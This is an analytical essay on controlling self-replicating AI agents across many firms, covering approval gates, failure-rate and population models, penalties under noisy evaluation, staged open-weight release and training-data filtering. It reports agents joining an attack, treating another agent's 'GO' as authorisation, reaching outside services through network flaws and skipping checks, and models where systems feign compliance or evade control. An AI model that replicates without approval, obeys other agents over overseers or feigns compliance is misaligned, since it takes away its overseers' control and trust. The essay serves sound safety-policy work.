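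The argument that the capability is immature has become weaker. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that, in Anthropic's October tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect that by the end of 2026 they will match the larger models that already complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. They estimate that replicators on household devices would take days to double in number, which is slow for malware but faster than policies are usually revised.

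### Evidence and the decision

Once the firms agree on a threshold, each has to show which side of it its agent is on. Saparning would score a deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. The deployment passes if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ stands for the thresholds that apply in that jurisdiction and field. This looks like the opposite of vague. Yet Saparning defines R as the expected probability and severity of harm, and E as the magnitude of effects on third parties. Read literally, the formula rejects a harmless system because its risk score is too low, and approves a dangerous one that keeps good logs. Saparning presumably means a high score to be good on every dimension. One firm's programmer would make that correction without noticing, another's would implement the formula as it stands, and their certificates would look the same.

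The evidence also has to describe the agent as the firm will run it. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better prompts and harnesses. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of their prompt, and the larger Qwen model did not refuse consistently, so a firm that tried only one version could get a refusal and honestly submit it as proof of safety. Saparning's system would check that every required document is present and store a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the file. A regulator could use the hashes to detect tampering, but not to determine whether the firm ran the right test.

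The specification also has to say who decides. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The 500 firms share no such structure, so "with approval" could mean the approval of the engineer who started the job, or even of another agent. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a hesitating agent took another agent's "GO" for authorisation. The specification should name a person or office outside the team that wants the copies, and require a signature that no agent can produce.

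The specification should also state whether that person may relax the rules because others have. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. It must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A company with a handful of rivals might apply this rule honestly, but among 500 operators there will always be a careless one that the others could use as an excuse to lower their own safeguards from the start.

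### When nobody answers

The specification has to state whether a request is approved or refused when the approver doesn't respond. An agent can ask for 50 more copies at three in the morning, when the approver is asleep. If the specification doesn't cover this case, a firm that treats silence as consent and a firm that treats it as refusal will both think they are following the rule.

OpenAI has a system called Control Room that stops the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety document. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier models also stops. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the machines briefly store the result of each permission check instead of repeating the check at every step.

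The specification also has to state a default for an alert that nobody has resolved, such as pausing all copying until someone clears it. Otherwise, a fast switch is of little use while people are deciding whether to press it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. Air and colleagues' chain of copies spread to three machines in about the same time.

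Other policies allow more discretion. Saparning lets missing evidence lead either to refusal or to human review, depending on local policy. In a version 2 text of its policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required level 3 safeguards in place immediately. Critics can press one company about what "promptly" meant, but for 500 firms, "no answer means no copy" is easier to apply and audit. Under that rule, large jobs stall whenever the approving office is offline, which will tempt firms to bypass the gate, so a small allowance of copies that need no individual approval would probably make it stronger.

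### What a copy inherits

If a gate allows a limited number of copies, its specification has to state whether the limit applies to each agent or to the whole task. Suppose the limit is 20. If it applies to each agent and copies inherit it, one agent can make 20 copies, those can make 400, and the next generation can number 8,000, without any agent breaking the rule. If it applies to the task, there are never more than 20 copies.

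Cadotte suggests that developers specify before deployment who may copy a model, what a successor inherits and which resources it can acquire. Copies inherit more than permissions. For example, if a coding agent has written in its notes that a certain security check slows things down, along with a way to skip it, every copy inherits those notes. Rana and Singh would require lineage records that document what a system descends from and what has changed, covering prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. An investigator could use these records to find the copies that received the bad note, but only after the fact. Eiben and colleagues would also screen each newborn robot for safe goals, because evolution can remove goals that designers built into the first robots. A firm could similarly run a short fixed test on any copy whose notes or instructions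 differ from its parent's.

The proposal from Müller and colleagues to reshape selection also belongs in this part of the specification. If a firm makes more copies of whichever agent closes the most tickets, it may end up selecting for agents that skip checks to close more. The specification can require firms to choose which agents to copy using a score that also penalizes skipped checks and unapproved helpers. Firms might resist this requirement more than any other because they are paying for closed tickets.

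### Ending a permission and checking on it

Revocation means withdrawing a permission so that a copy can no longer run or get service from others. The specification has to state the grounds for revocation, the deadline and which copies it covers. Saparning's certificates expire, and an authority can suspend or revoke them earlier after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. But a firm that loses the certificate for its original agent could comply and still run 20 copies of it, each with its own certificate. Revocation therefore has to cover an agent's descendants unless someone has approved them again.

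If each firm checks only itself, outsiders won't know whether any of this happens. Eiben and colleagues thought evolving robots were more likely to escape control by ceasing to share data than by reproducing in secret, and they proposed a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's black box. For a coding agent, this means logs stored where neither the agent nor its copies can edit them, and an outsider who reads them. Monitoring also costs money, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. A firm that runs open weights on its own hardware can avoid that overhead by switching the monitoring off, and only an outside check would reveal it.

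A usable rule for the 500 firms might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Field | Rule for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Event | Any new running instance, changed weights or instructions, new machine, new tool or password, and any program written by the agent that calls a model |
| Threshold | More than 20 instances at once on one task, any change to the weights, or any machine or password not on the firm's list |
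| Evidence | Tests of the model and harness as the firm will run them, including a shutdown test with all copies active |
| Decision | A named officer outside the team, and a body shared by the firms for more than 200 instances |
| No answer | The request fails, and an unresolved alert pauses all copying |
| Inheritance | A copy gets its parent's task notes, but no passwords and no right to make copies |
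| Withdrawal | Permission lapses after 24 hours without renewal, and revocation covers all descendants |
| Checking | Logs that the agent cannot edit, and unannounced shutdown tests by an outside auditor |

The first firm's 300 instances now need a decision from the shared body. The second firm's new agent counts as an instance, the third firm's overnight fine-tuning changes the weights, and the fourth firm's password has to go on the list. Edits to task notes need no decision, a gap in closure that the firms would accept to get work done.

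### If complete control is out of reach

None of this binds a firm that ignores it. Müller and colleagues hold that control has to be complete, because an incomplete gate selects for whatever gets round it. A sceptic could reply that complete control is unattainable, so a gate is at best wasted effort and at worst selects for evasion. The sceptic's premise is hard to dispute for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Cadotte's threat scenarios include people who deliberately release self-replicating agents outside any authorised system, and Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator running on household devices would have no central point to shut off.

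The author of a gate can state each guarantee for a particular class of systems and under listed assumptions, as Cadotte does. Suppose 460 of the 500 firms apply the table and 40 do not. If agents at the 460 cannot bypass the software that launches copies, the specification can guarantee that no task there has more than 20 copies without a signature, that every copy stops within a day unless someone renews it, and that an investigator can trace each copy to its parent and its firm. It guarantees nothing about the other 40 firms, the number of copies in the world, or whether the authorised copies do harm. Cadotte treats preventing harm as a separate requirement because agents can hurt people while reproducing within the rules.

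These limited guarantees still affect the copies outside the gate. Cadotte shows that unauthorised copies can accumulate even if each line of them is dying out, as long as a growing authorised population keeps producing new ones. If copies at 460 firms have no spare passwords and no right to copy themselves, fewer should escape. Signatures also help, because a defender who finds an unsigned copy on a server can rule out that it is a customer's legitimate job.

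Selection remains a worry, but the gate's designers can close each escape route as they learn of it. Eiben and colleagues expect that controls on evolving machines would need this kind of continual adjustment, as in an arms race. The specification must therefore also require firms to report every escape and how it happened. Firms will be reluctant to report something that embarrasses them in front of customers and competitors, and a voluntary agreement among 500 of them would probably not overcome that reluctance.

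## How small failure rates add up across operators and copies

Firms that apply a gate will still sometimes let a copy slip past it. Suppose each of n operators has a probability p of doing so in a given year, and that one operator's failure makes another's no more or less likely. A single operator gets through the year without a failure with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

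1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, a single operator would fail about once in a thousand years. Among 1,000 such operators, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require each operator to fail only about once in 100,000 years. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for a separate safety margin for open-weight models because few safeguards remain after release, and points out that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to these models. The formula gives a second reason for a separate margin, because keeping the overall risk at a level acceptable for one operator requires each of 1,000 operators to have a failure rate roughly 1,000 times lower.

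Operators also differ in how often they fail. Suppose 460 careful firms each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and 40 careless firms each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one failure that year is 92%. Halving the careful firms' failure rate would lower it to 90%, while halving the careless firms' rate instead would lower it to 77%, so an inspector with limited time should visit the careless firms.

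The formula treats a year with one failure the same as a year with fifty, which makes sense only if one failure is enough to do the damage. That is roughly true when copies cannot be recalled. If many companies host a closed model and one of them leaks the weights, the other companies' precautions no longer matter. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but one operator could still release an agent that keeps copying itself. If operators can find and delete escaped copies within a day, it is more useful to estimate how many failures will occur and how long each will last.

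The expected number of failures is n × p, or one a year in the example. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same formula to requests, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 gives ten failures per million requests. The paper presents this as a first approximation that assumes independence. The average holds without independence as long as the rate is right, but independence determines whether the failures are scattered or happen all at once.

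### When operators fail together

Suppose that all 1,000 operators run the same model and can fail only through a shared flaw, which surfaces with probability 0.001 a year. The chance of any failure in a year is then 0.1%, compared with 63% if the operators failed independently at the same rate. The expected number of failures is still one a year, because all 1,000 operators fail together in one year out of a thousand on average. This is better if one escaped copy does all the damage, but much worse if the damage grows with the number of failures or if operators rely on one another to clean up.

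Real operators fall somewhere in between. They configure their systems separately, but many of their products run on the same few base models, and a fix reaches only the operators who install it. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents and 23 models to generate 48 programs from one specification. The programs often failed together.

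Failures can be even more correlated among agents that share an environment. More than half of the OpenAI agents on the shared message board joined the July attack on Hugging Face. That would be practically impossible if each had joined independently with a small probability. The intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models also had a common cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test environments connected to the internet, while the prompt told Claude they were not. The models treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

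Shared flaws do the most harm when an operator relies on several layers of defence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they share the same weakness, the stack fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single safeguard. An operator could easily build such a stack by having one model write the agents' code, review it and approve the copies. Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than hoped, because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

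### Escapes against removals

Defenders can remove some escaped copies, so the number at large depends on how many get out and how long they last. Cadotte's finding that unauthorised copies can accumulate while each line of them is dying out comes from a model with two populations. H(t) is the number of authorised agents in generation t, and U(t) is the number of unauthorised copies:

H(t+1) = aH(t)

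U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t)

The authorised population grows by a factor of *a* each generation. Each unauthorised copy leaves *b* successors on average, and each authorised agent produces *c* unauthorised copies. Cadotte assumes that *a* is above 1 and *b* is below 1, so the authorised population expands, and any group of unauthorised copies would shrink if no others joined it.

Suppose a firm starts with 1,000 authorised agents and no unauthorised copies, with a = 1.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.01. In the first generation 10 copies escape. These leave 5 successors in the second, when 1,100 authorised agents add 11 more, for a total of 16. The third generation has 8 + 12.1, or about 20. Every batch of escaped copies halves each generation, but every new batch is 10% larger than the one before. Adding up what remains of all the batches gives

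U(t) = cH(0) × (a^t − b^t) / (a − b)

After 20 generations, there are about 112 unauthorised copies. By then b^t is almost zero, so the authorised and unauthorised populations both grow by 10% a generation, and the unauthorised population stays at about 1.7% of the size of the authorised one. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Change | Unauthorised copies after 20 generations |
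|---|---|
| None | 112 |
| Halve b, so that escaped copies die out faster | 79 |
| Set b to zero, so that escaped copies leave no successors | 61 |
| Halve c, so that half as many copies escape | 56 |
| Set a to 1, so that the authorised population stops growing | 20 |

In this case, preventing half the escapes (halving c) does more than removing every escaped copy before it can reproduce, because most of the copies present at any time have only just escaped. But when b is above two-thirds of a, halving b does more in the long run than halving c. With b = 0.9, for example, there would be about 330 unauthorised copies after 20 generations. Halving b would reduce that to 104, and halving c would reduce it to 165. A firm that doesn't know how long escaped copies survive can't tell which to spend money on.

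If b is above 1, the escaped copies multiply without any help from the firm. The replicators on household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe would do this, since their number would double in days. Once such a population is growing much faster than the authorised one, halving c delays it by only about one doubling time, so one early escape can matter more than everything the firm does afterwards.

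A gate can also limit a, the growth of the authorised population, by refusing requests for new agents. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) calculates how strict the gate has to be. If each agent makes eight requests to start another, the approver must grant fewer than one in eight to keep the average number of successors per agent below one. In simulations, refusing about 89% of requests contained the population every time, but when the refusal rate was about 86%, the population reached 100,000 agents in 21% of runs. A limit on the total number of agents ever started contains the population whatever the approval rate.

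### Growth that separate tests miss

A population of agents may not shrink even if an evaluator tests each group separately and finds that it shrinks. Cadotte gives several examples, including one where two lineages supply each other's needs. One might have credentials that the other needs to copy itself, while the other has spare computing power.

Cadotte simulated such a pair, starting with 256 agents in each lineage. An agent had a 75% chance of leaving a successor, plus a chance of leaving a second if it met an agent from the other lineage. When run alone, each lineage shrank to about 8 agents on average after 12 generations, and neither grew in any of 32 runs. When they were run together, both grew in all 32 runs, reaching about 5,000 agents each.

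The two lineages grow together only if there are enough agents of both kinds to meet. In the equations behind the simulation, the break-even point is 128 agents in each lineage. A larger total doesn't guarantee growth. Populations of 512 and 26 die out, while populations of 256 and 64 shrink for a few generations and then take off. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) also holds that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. When operators are independent, the two lineages might belong to firms that don't know of each other, and neither firm would have a reason to test them together.

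Changes in the rules can cause growth too. Suppose a company has two pools of servers. Under rule A, only agents in pool 2 may reproduce, and each leaves two successors in pool 1 before it shuts down. Rule B swaps the two pools. If the company keeps either rule, every agent is gone within two generations, because the successors land in a pool where they may not reproduce. If it alternates the rules, successors always land where they may reproduce next, and the population doubles every generation. Starting from one agent, the population would pass a trillion after 40 generations.

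That example is artificially neat, so Cadotte also tried rules under which both pools always leave some successors. Each rule still suppressed the population when it stayed in force, but 58 of the 256 possible eight-step schedules produced growth when repeated. Operators change the rules whenever they patch a defence or move work between platforms, so they could cause such growth by accident. In Cadotte's example, keeping each rule in force for at least two generations before switching is enough to prevent it.

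A population can also become riskier without any agent changing its behaviour, if the riskier agents leave more successors. Suppose nine agents each have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy, and a tenth has a 51% chance. The average is 6%, below a permitted ceiling of 11%. If the riskier kind leaves two successors for every one that the safer kind leaves, the average rises to 10.1% in the next generation and 16.4% in the one after. A certificate based on the first measurement would then be invalid by the second generation, because the average would exceed the ceiling.

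The biologists claim that imperfect control selects for agents that can escape it. Suppose a defence halves the reproduction of the safer agents, while the risky one evades it and keeps replacing itself. The risky kind then makes up a growing share of the population, as they predict. Yet the expected number of escapes over eight generations falls from 4.8 to about 4.3, because fewer agents are left to cause them. If the operator instead keeps ten agents running by replacing lost agents with copies from whichever lineages survive, the expected number rises to 22.3. So a defence that selects for evasion can still reduce escapes if the population is allowed to shrink, and an operator that needs a fixed number of agents should replace lost ones with copies of a tested original.

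### A bound on the expected burden

Cadotte's main positive result is a certificate for the whole population, meaning a condition that an evaluator can check and a guarantee that follows from it. It limits the expected "burden", which can be any cost the evaluator chooses to count, such as hours spent on cleaning up after escapes. In simplified notation,

expected burden ≤ B + e × d × (W + S) / (1 − q)

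Here B is the burden if nothing escapes, W is the expected number of authorised agents at the start, weighted by kind if the evaluator wishes, and S is the most that can ever join from outside, weighted the same way. Apart from those arrivals, the expected count must fall to at most q times its previous value each generation, where q is below 1. The expected number of attempts to reproduce over the whole run is then at most (W + S)(1 + q + q² + …) = (W + S)/(1 − q). Each attempt has a chance of at most e of producing an unauthorised copy, and each such copy adds at most d to the burden.

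The assumptions are demanding. The count must shrink under every rule the operator might use, with the same weights each time, so that the certificate still holds when the operator alternates between rules. These rules include any that agents could acquire by inheritance, so the certificate needs closure. The expected number of attempts in a generation must not exceed the count, and the total admitted from outside must be finite. The limits e and d must hold whatever has happened before, so even after one escape, the probability of the next cannot exceed e. Under these assumptions, the operator can switch rules in response to events, and escapes don't have to be independent.

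Cadotte applies the certificate to a service that runs 100 coding agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt to produce a successor and then leaves. The rule in force determines which one of the pools may produce authorised successors, and these go to the other pool. An eligible agent succeeds with a probability of at most 75%, so q = 0.75 and the expected number of attempts over the whole run is at most 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400. An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of causing an escape that takes four units of quarantine work. In pool 2 the chance is 5%, but an escape takes one unit. The service quarantines every escaped copy before it can reproduce.

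The expected total over 400 attempts is at most 0.05 × 400 = 20 units, because each attempt adds an average of 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2. An evaluator who combined the worst figure for each quantity, the 5% from pool 2 and the four units from pool 1, would get 0.05 × 4 × 400 = 80 units, which is too high because no attempt has both. An evaluator who tested each rule separately would get a bound of 8.75, which is too low because alternating the rules can bring the expected burden to about 18.

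The bound of 20 units applies to the average, so for a single run it guarantees only that the chance of reaching 100 units or more is at most 20%. The requirement that q be below 1 is a bigger limitation, because the authorised population must then die out in the long run, which rules out the growing firm with 1,000 agents. Even the two-pool service loses its overall limit if it admits one new agent every generation, since the expected work keeps adding up. A business that intends to keep running agents can still use the method to set a budget for a fixed period, then check the assumptions again.

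### Penalties and mistaken evaluations

Cadotte takes the chance of escape as an input, but whoever controls computing power and deployment can try to change it by penalising systems that misbehave. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask which kinds of system would spread under such penalties if the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. In their model, a compliant system spends some resources on helping people, which leaves less for making copies. A self-directed system spends everything on copies. Two other kinds are also self-directed, but one spends some resources on looking compliant and the other on copying itself outside the channels people control.

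The evaluator misjudges compliant and openly self-directed systems with probability ε, and a system judged self-directed loses a share π of its copies. Writing k for the cost of compliance, f for the cost of feigning it and v for the cost of evasion, the four kinds grow at these rates, relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises:

| Kind of system | Relative growth |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
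| Compliant | (1 − k)(1 − επ) |
| Feigning compliance | 1 − f |
| Evading control | 1 − v |

Whichever kind grows fastest takes over. According to Lo and Zhao's Proposition 7, compliance beats open self-direction only if the penalty is high enough:

π > k / (1 − 2ε + kε)

It beats feigning and evasion only if the penalty is also low enough, where min(f, v) is the cheaper of the two:

π < (min(f, v) − k) / (ε(1 − k))

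The penalty can be too high because the evaluator sometimes penalises compliant systems by mistake, while feigning and evasion always work in the model. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, feigning by 15% and evasion by 20%, and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. Compliant systems grow fastest if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. At a penalty of 10%, self-directed systems grow slightly faster than compliant ones (0.910 against 0.891). At 90%, systems that feign compliance grow fastest (0.850 against 0.819 for compliant ones), and the population would look well behaved to the evaluator.

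The evaluator's accuracy matters more here than the size of the penalty. If the evaluator in this example were wrong 20% of the time, the workable range of penalties would shrink to between 16% and 28%. If it were wrong 30% of the time, no penalty would favour genuine compliance. With perfect evaluations, the penalty would have no upper limit, provided that feigning and evasion still cost more than compliance. Open release threatens that condition because anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware, which may make working outside the controlled channels cost less than complying. If it does, evasion outgrows compliance whatever the penalty or the evaluator's accuracy.

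The assumption that feigning always works is too pessimistic. Surprise inspections that sometimes expose feigning would make it less worthwhile and raise the upper limit. Lo and Zhao also acknowledge that human organisations decide much of what spreads, and a customer can drop a product for reasons unrelated to its evaluation. Still, as the model shows, responding to every failure with a heavier penalty carries a real danger.

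### When the penalties stop

A penalty changes which systems are common, but complying still has drawbacks, so self-directed systems regain their advantage once people can no longer enforce the penalty. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if people then support both kinds equally. If compliance shrinks a lineage by 5% relative to a self-directed one in each cycle of training and deployment, and there are 50 cycles in a human generation, a fully compliant lineage falls to about 8% of its former relative size (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). If the penalties had favoured feigned compliance, there would be no real increase in compliance to lose.

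Compliance can survive without penalties if people keep favouring it by other means. Lo and Zhao's main idea depends on shared failures, in which systems built on the same weights can all go down at once across operators. If people restore the helpful systems first, helpfulness works as insurance for the whole lineage. If people judge perfectly which systems to restore, there are no other rewards, and systems cannot restore themselves, selection sustains a share of helpful behaviour equal to the chance of a shared failure divided by the disadvantage of helping. For example, if 2% of cycles bring such a failure and helping carries a 10% disadvantage, the share is 20%. The share is lower if people judge less accurately or systems can restore themselves.

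Helpful behaviour could decline slowly. In simulations where people still favoured helpful systems after failures, its average share stayed at or above 87% through the first human generation, and typically took another 11 to 44 generations to get close to its long-run level. That delay of centuries offers little reassurance about open-weight models, because an operator who has the weights can fine-tune the helpful behaviour away without waiting for selection to remove it.

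People might also lose the ability to enforce penalties. Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent of AI is a disadvantage in normal times and helps only when AI systems fail. The rarer such failures become, the less independence people keep, and the weaker the penalties they can impose. They model this as natural selection among humans, which seems far too slow for a skill that an organisation can lose when a few employees retire. But the incentive they describe doesn't depend on natural selection, and a firm could respond to it within a year.

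### What nobody has measured

All the numbers used in these formulas so far are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often authorised agents in ordinary use produce unauthorised copies, how long such copies last or how many successors they leave. Air and colleagues instead measured how often agents succeed when told to make copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents in a simulated environment where an automated process keeps shutting down their services. This can show how agents react to repeated shutdowns, but not how often they face them in real deployments.

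Cadotte writes that current AI systems generally show only some of the features the framework assumes, and that estimating the chance of these failures requires measuring how deployed agents reproduce and interact. No one has measured whether inherited differences help some agents leave more copies, or whether one operator's agents help another's spread. For penalties, the missing figures are the evaluator's error rate on deployed systems and the burden on an agent of complying, feigning compliance or evading. If feigning were less burdensome than complying, no level of penalty would work.

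Lo and Zhao show how much the answer can depend on assumed values. They had no record of shared failures to estimate how often these occur, so they drew 400,000 combinations of assumed values and checked whether selection would keep AI helpful enough for humans to survive. It did in 2.4% of them. When they made four of the assumed ranges more favourable, the share rose to 99.7%. They warn against reading either figure as a probability.

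Operators could estimate escape rates themselves by logging every launch and every escape, but showing that a rate is very low takes many launches. A firm that starts 3,000 comparable agents and sees no escape can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, if the launches are independent. A thousand firms with the same record could pool their data and put the rate below one in a million with the same confidence. But their agents would have to be similar enough to compare, and any escape that a firm failed to notice would count as a clean launch.

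## The decision to release weights and the safeguards that survive it

Publishing the weights is the last decision a developer makes alone about its model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the launch of gpt-oss, planned for the following week, to do more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, on why the standard for release was so high: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model a month later.

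No outside body had to agree to the release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers make these decisions on their own judgement, without shared standards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every precaution before release matters more because nobody can undo it afterward.

Each developer controls only its own model, though. Meta did more than any other company to popularise open weights, but in April 2026 it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the supply of open models continued with little disruption.

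### Releasing in stages

A developer can delay releasing weights, which is irreversible, and use the time to look for problems. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing smaller versions first. The weights of the largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Later releases have been much faster. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own servers on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

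Eleven days is a short time to find out how people misuse a model. OpenAI took nearly two months after the first signs of trouble with its own agents to stop the July tests. For its stages to work as gates, a developer would need to decide beforehand what to look for and what would make it stop. The table shows one way to do this, with illustrative stopping conditions because no standard specifies any.

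| Stage | Who has access | What the developer watches | What would stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Its own staff | Dangerous abilities, including after hostile modification | The modified model crosses a threshold set in advance |
| Gated access | Vetted researchers and defenders | Faults its own tests missed, and flaws the model finds in widely used software | A serious fault it can't fix, or software flaws that defenders need more time to repair |
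| Hosted access | Anyone with an account | Real uses, attempted misuse, and what customers do with a fine-tuning service | Serious misuse that only filters and account bans are holding back |
| Smaller open version | Anyone | Public derivatives and reports of harm | Harmful derivatives that the full model would make much more capable |
| Full weights | Anyone | Public derivatives and reports of harm | Nothing, because no stage is left |

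A hosted service's safety record can mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If the service's filters catch a thousand attempts to plan an attack and none succeeds, the service looks safe, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. The thousand attempts are therefore a reason to withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues make a related point about fine-tuning services, which let customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. A developer using such a service to prepare for an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people would do with the weights.

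Some technical options fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A developer could keep some layers of the network on its own servers and let users run the rest, but then the two sides must exchange data for every word of output, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead make the model run only on certified hardware, which many smaller users couldn't get. Or it could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing software can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, but today's open models have billions.

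*Staged release*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of releasing models in stages because few releases advance the frontier by much, and small advances hardly need a gradual rollout. That objection is fair for a model that stays on a company's servers, but moving from hosting a model to publishing its weights is a large step even if the model is barely better than the last one.

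A delay also gives defenders a head start. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, plans to combine staged releases with support for defenders, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. How much time defenders gain depends on who is waiting for the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that a small hospital may be unable to run a model even after release, because it lacks the memory, chips or staff to integrate it. The release of DeepSeek-R1 made it easier for several kinds of user to find a substitute for what an American laboratory was withholding. Withholding a model might delay a criminal group with good engineers by a few weeks and the hospital by a year.

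### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Operators can run a model without any filter that normally runs alongside it, so researchers have looked for safeguards in the weights. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. If this works, the model will still lack the knowledge to answer dangerous questions after an operator removes its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could bear on weapons, using harmless stand-in knowledge and models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. Its filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small language model then classifies the rest by their content and rejects those that score above a threshold. This second step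 used 0.83% as much computing power as training. A cruder version skipped the second step and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training set, including many harmless documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two sets of questions about the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted relearning the removed material during up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

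In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still not many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues think thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars. Good training text may be harder to get than the computing power. The harmless stand-in data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous text should be harder to assemble, although nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

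Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A document on a harmless subject may contain one dangerous sentence, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology.

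An ordinary, unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, to predict medical text equally well. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored at around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These are small models and medicine is a proxy, so the 7,000-fold figure may not carry over to weapons knowledge in a model a hundred times the size, although both methods did work better on larger models.

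Filtering has also failed, most prominently with gpt-oss. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data on a subject leaves a great deal to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the aim was to remove nearly all of it. Wallace and colleagues see a possible upside, since an attacker may not gain much by training the model on the missing half.

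Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of filtering a developer has done. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most open releases include the weights but not the training data, and according to Casper and colleagues, the accompanying documents often omit how much data the developer removed. A gate that accepted "we filtered the data" as evidence would pass both gpt-oss and a *Deep Ignorance* model.

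Even after thorough filtering, a model can use facts it never learned if an operator supplies them, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given passages containing the answers, though someone who can find the right passage has less need of the model. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving than ordinary ones, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being offensive requires no precise facts.

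Hacking may be the largest gap in filtering. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software, and customers pay for models that program well. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. Self-replication raises the same problem because it relies largely on ordinary system administration.

### Making safeguards expensive to remove

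Tamper-resistant training aims to make it hard to extract dangerous knowledge that a model may already contain. Some methods simulate an attack during training and reward the model for withstanding it. Others, such as circuit breaking, scramble the model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Since enough further training undoes any safeguard, including filtering, tamper resistance should be measured by how much further training it withstands, just as a safe is rated by how many hours it withstands a drill.

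According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite research that used fewer than 100 examples to reverse "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model.

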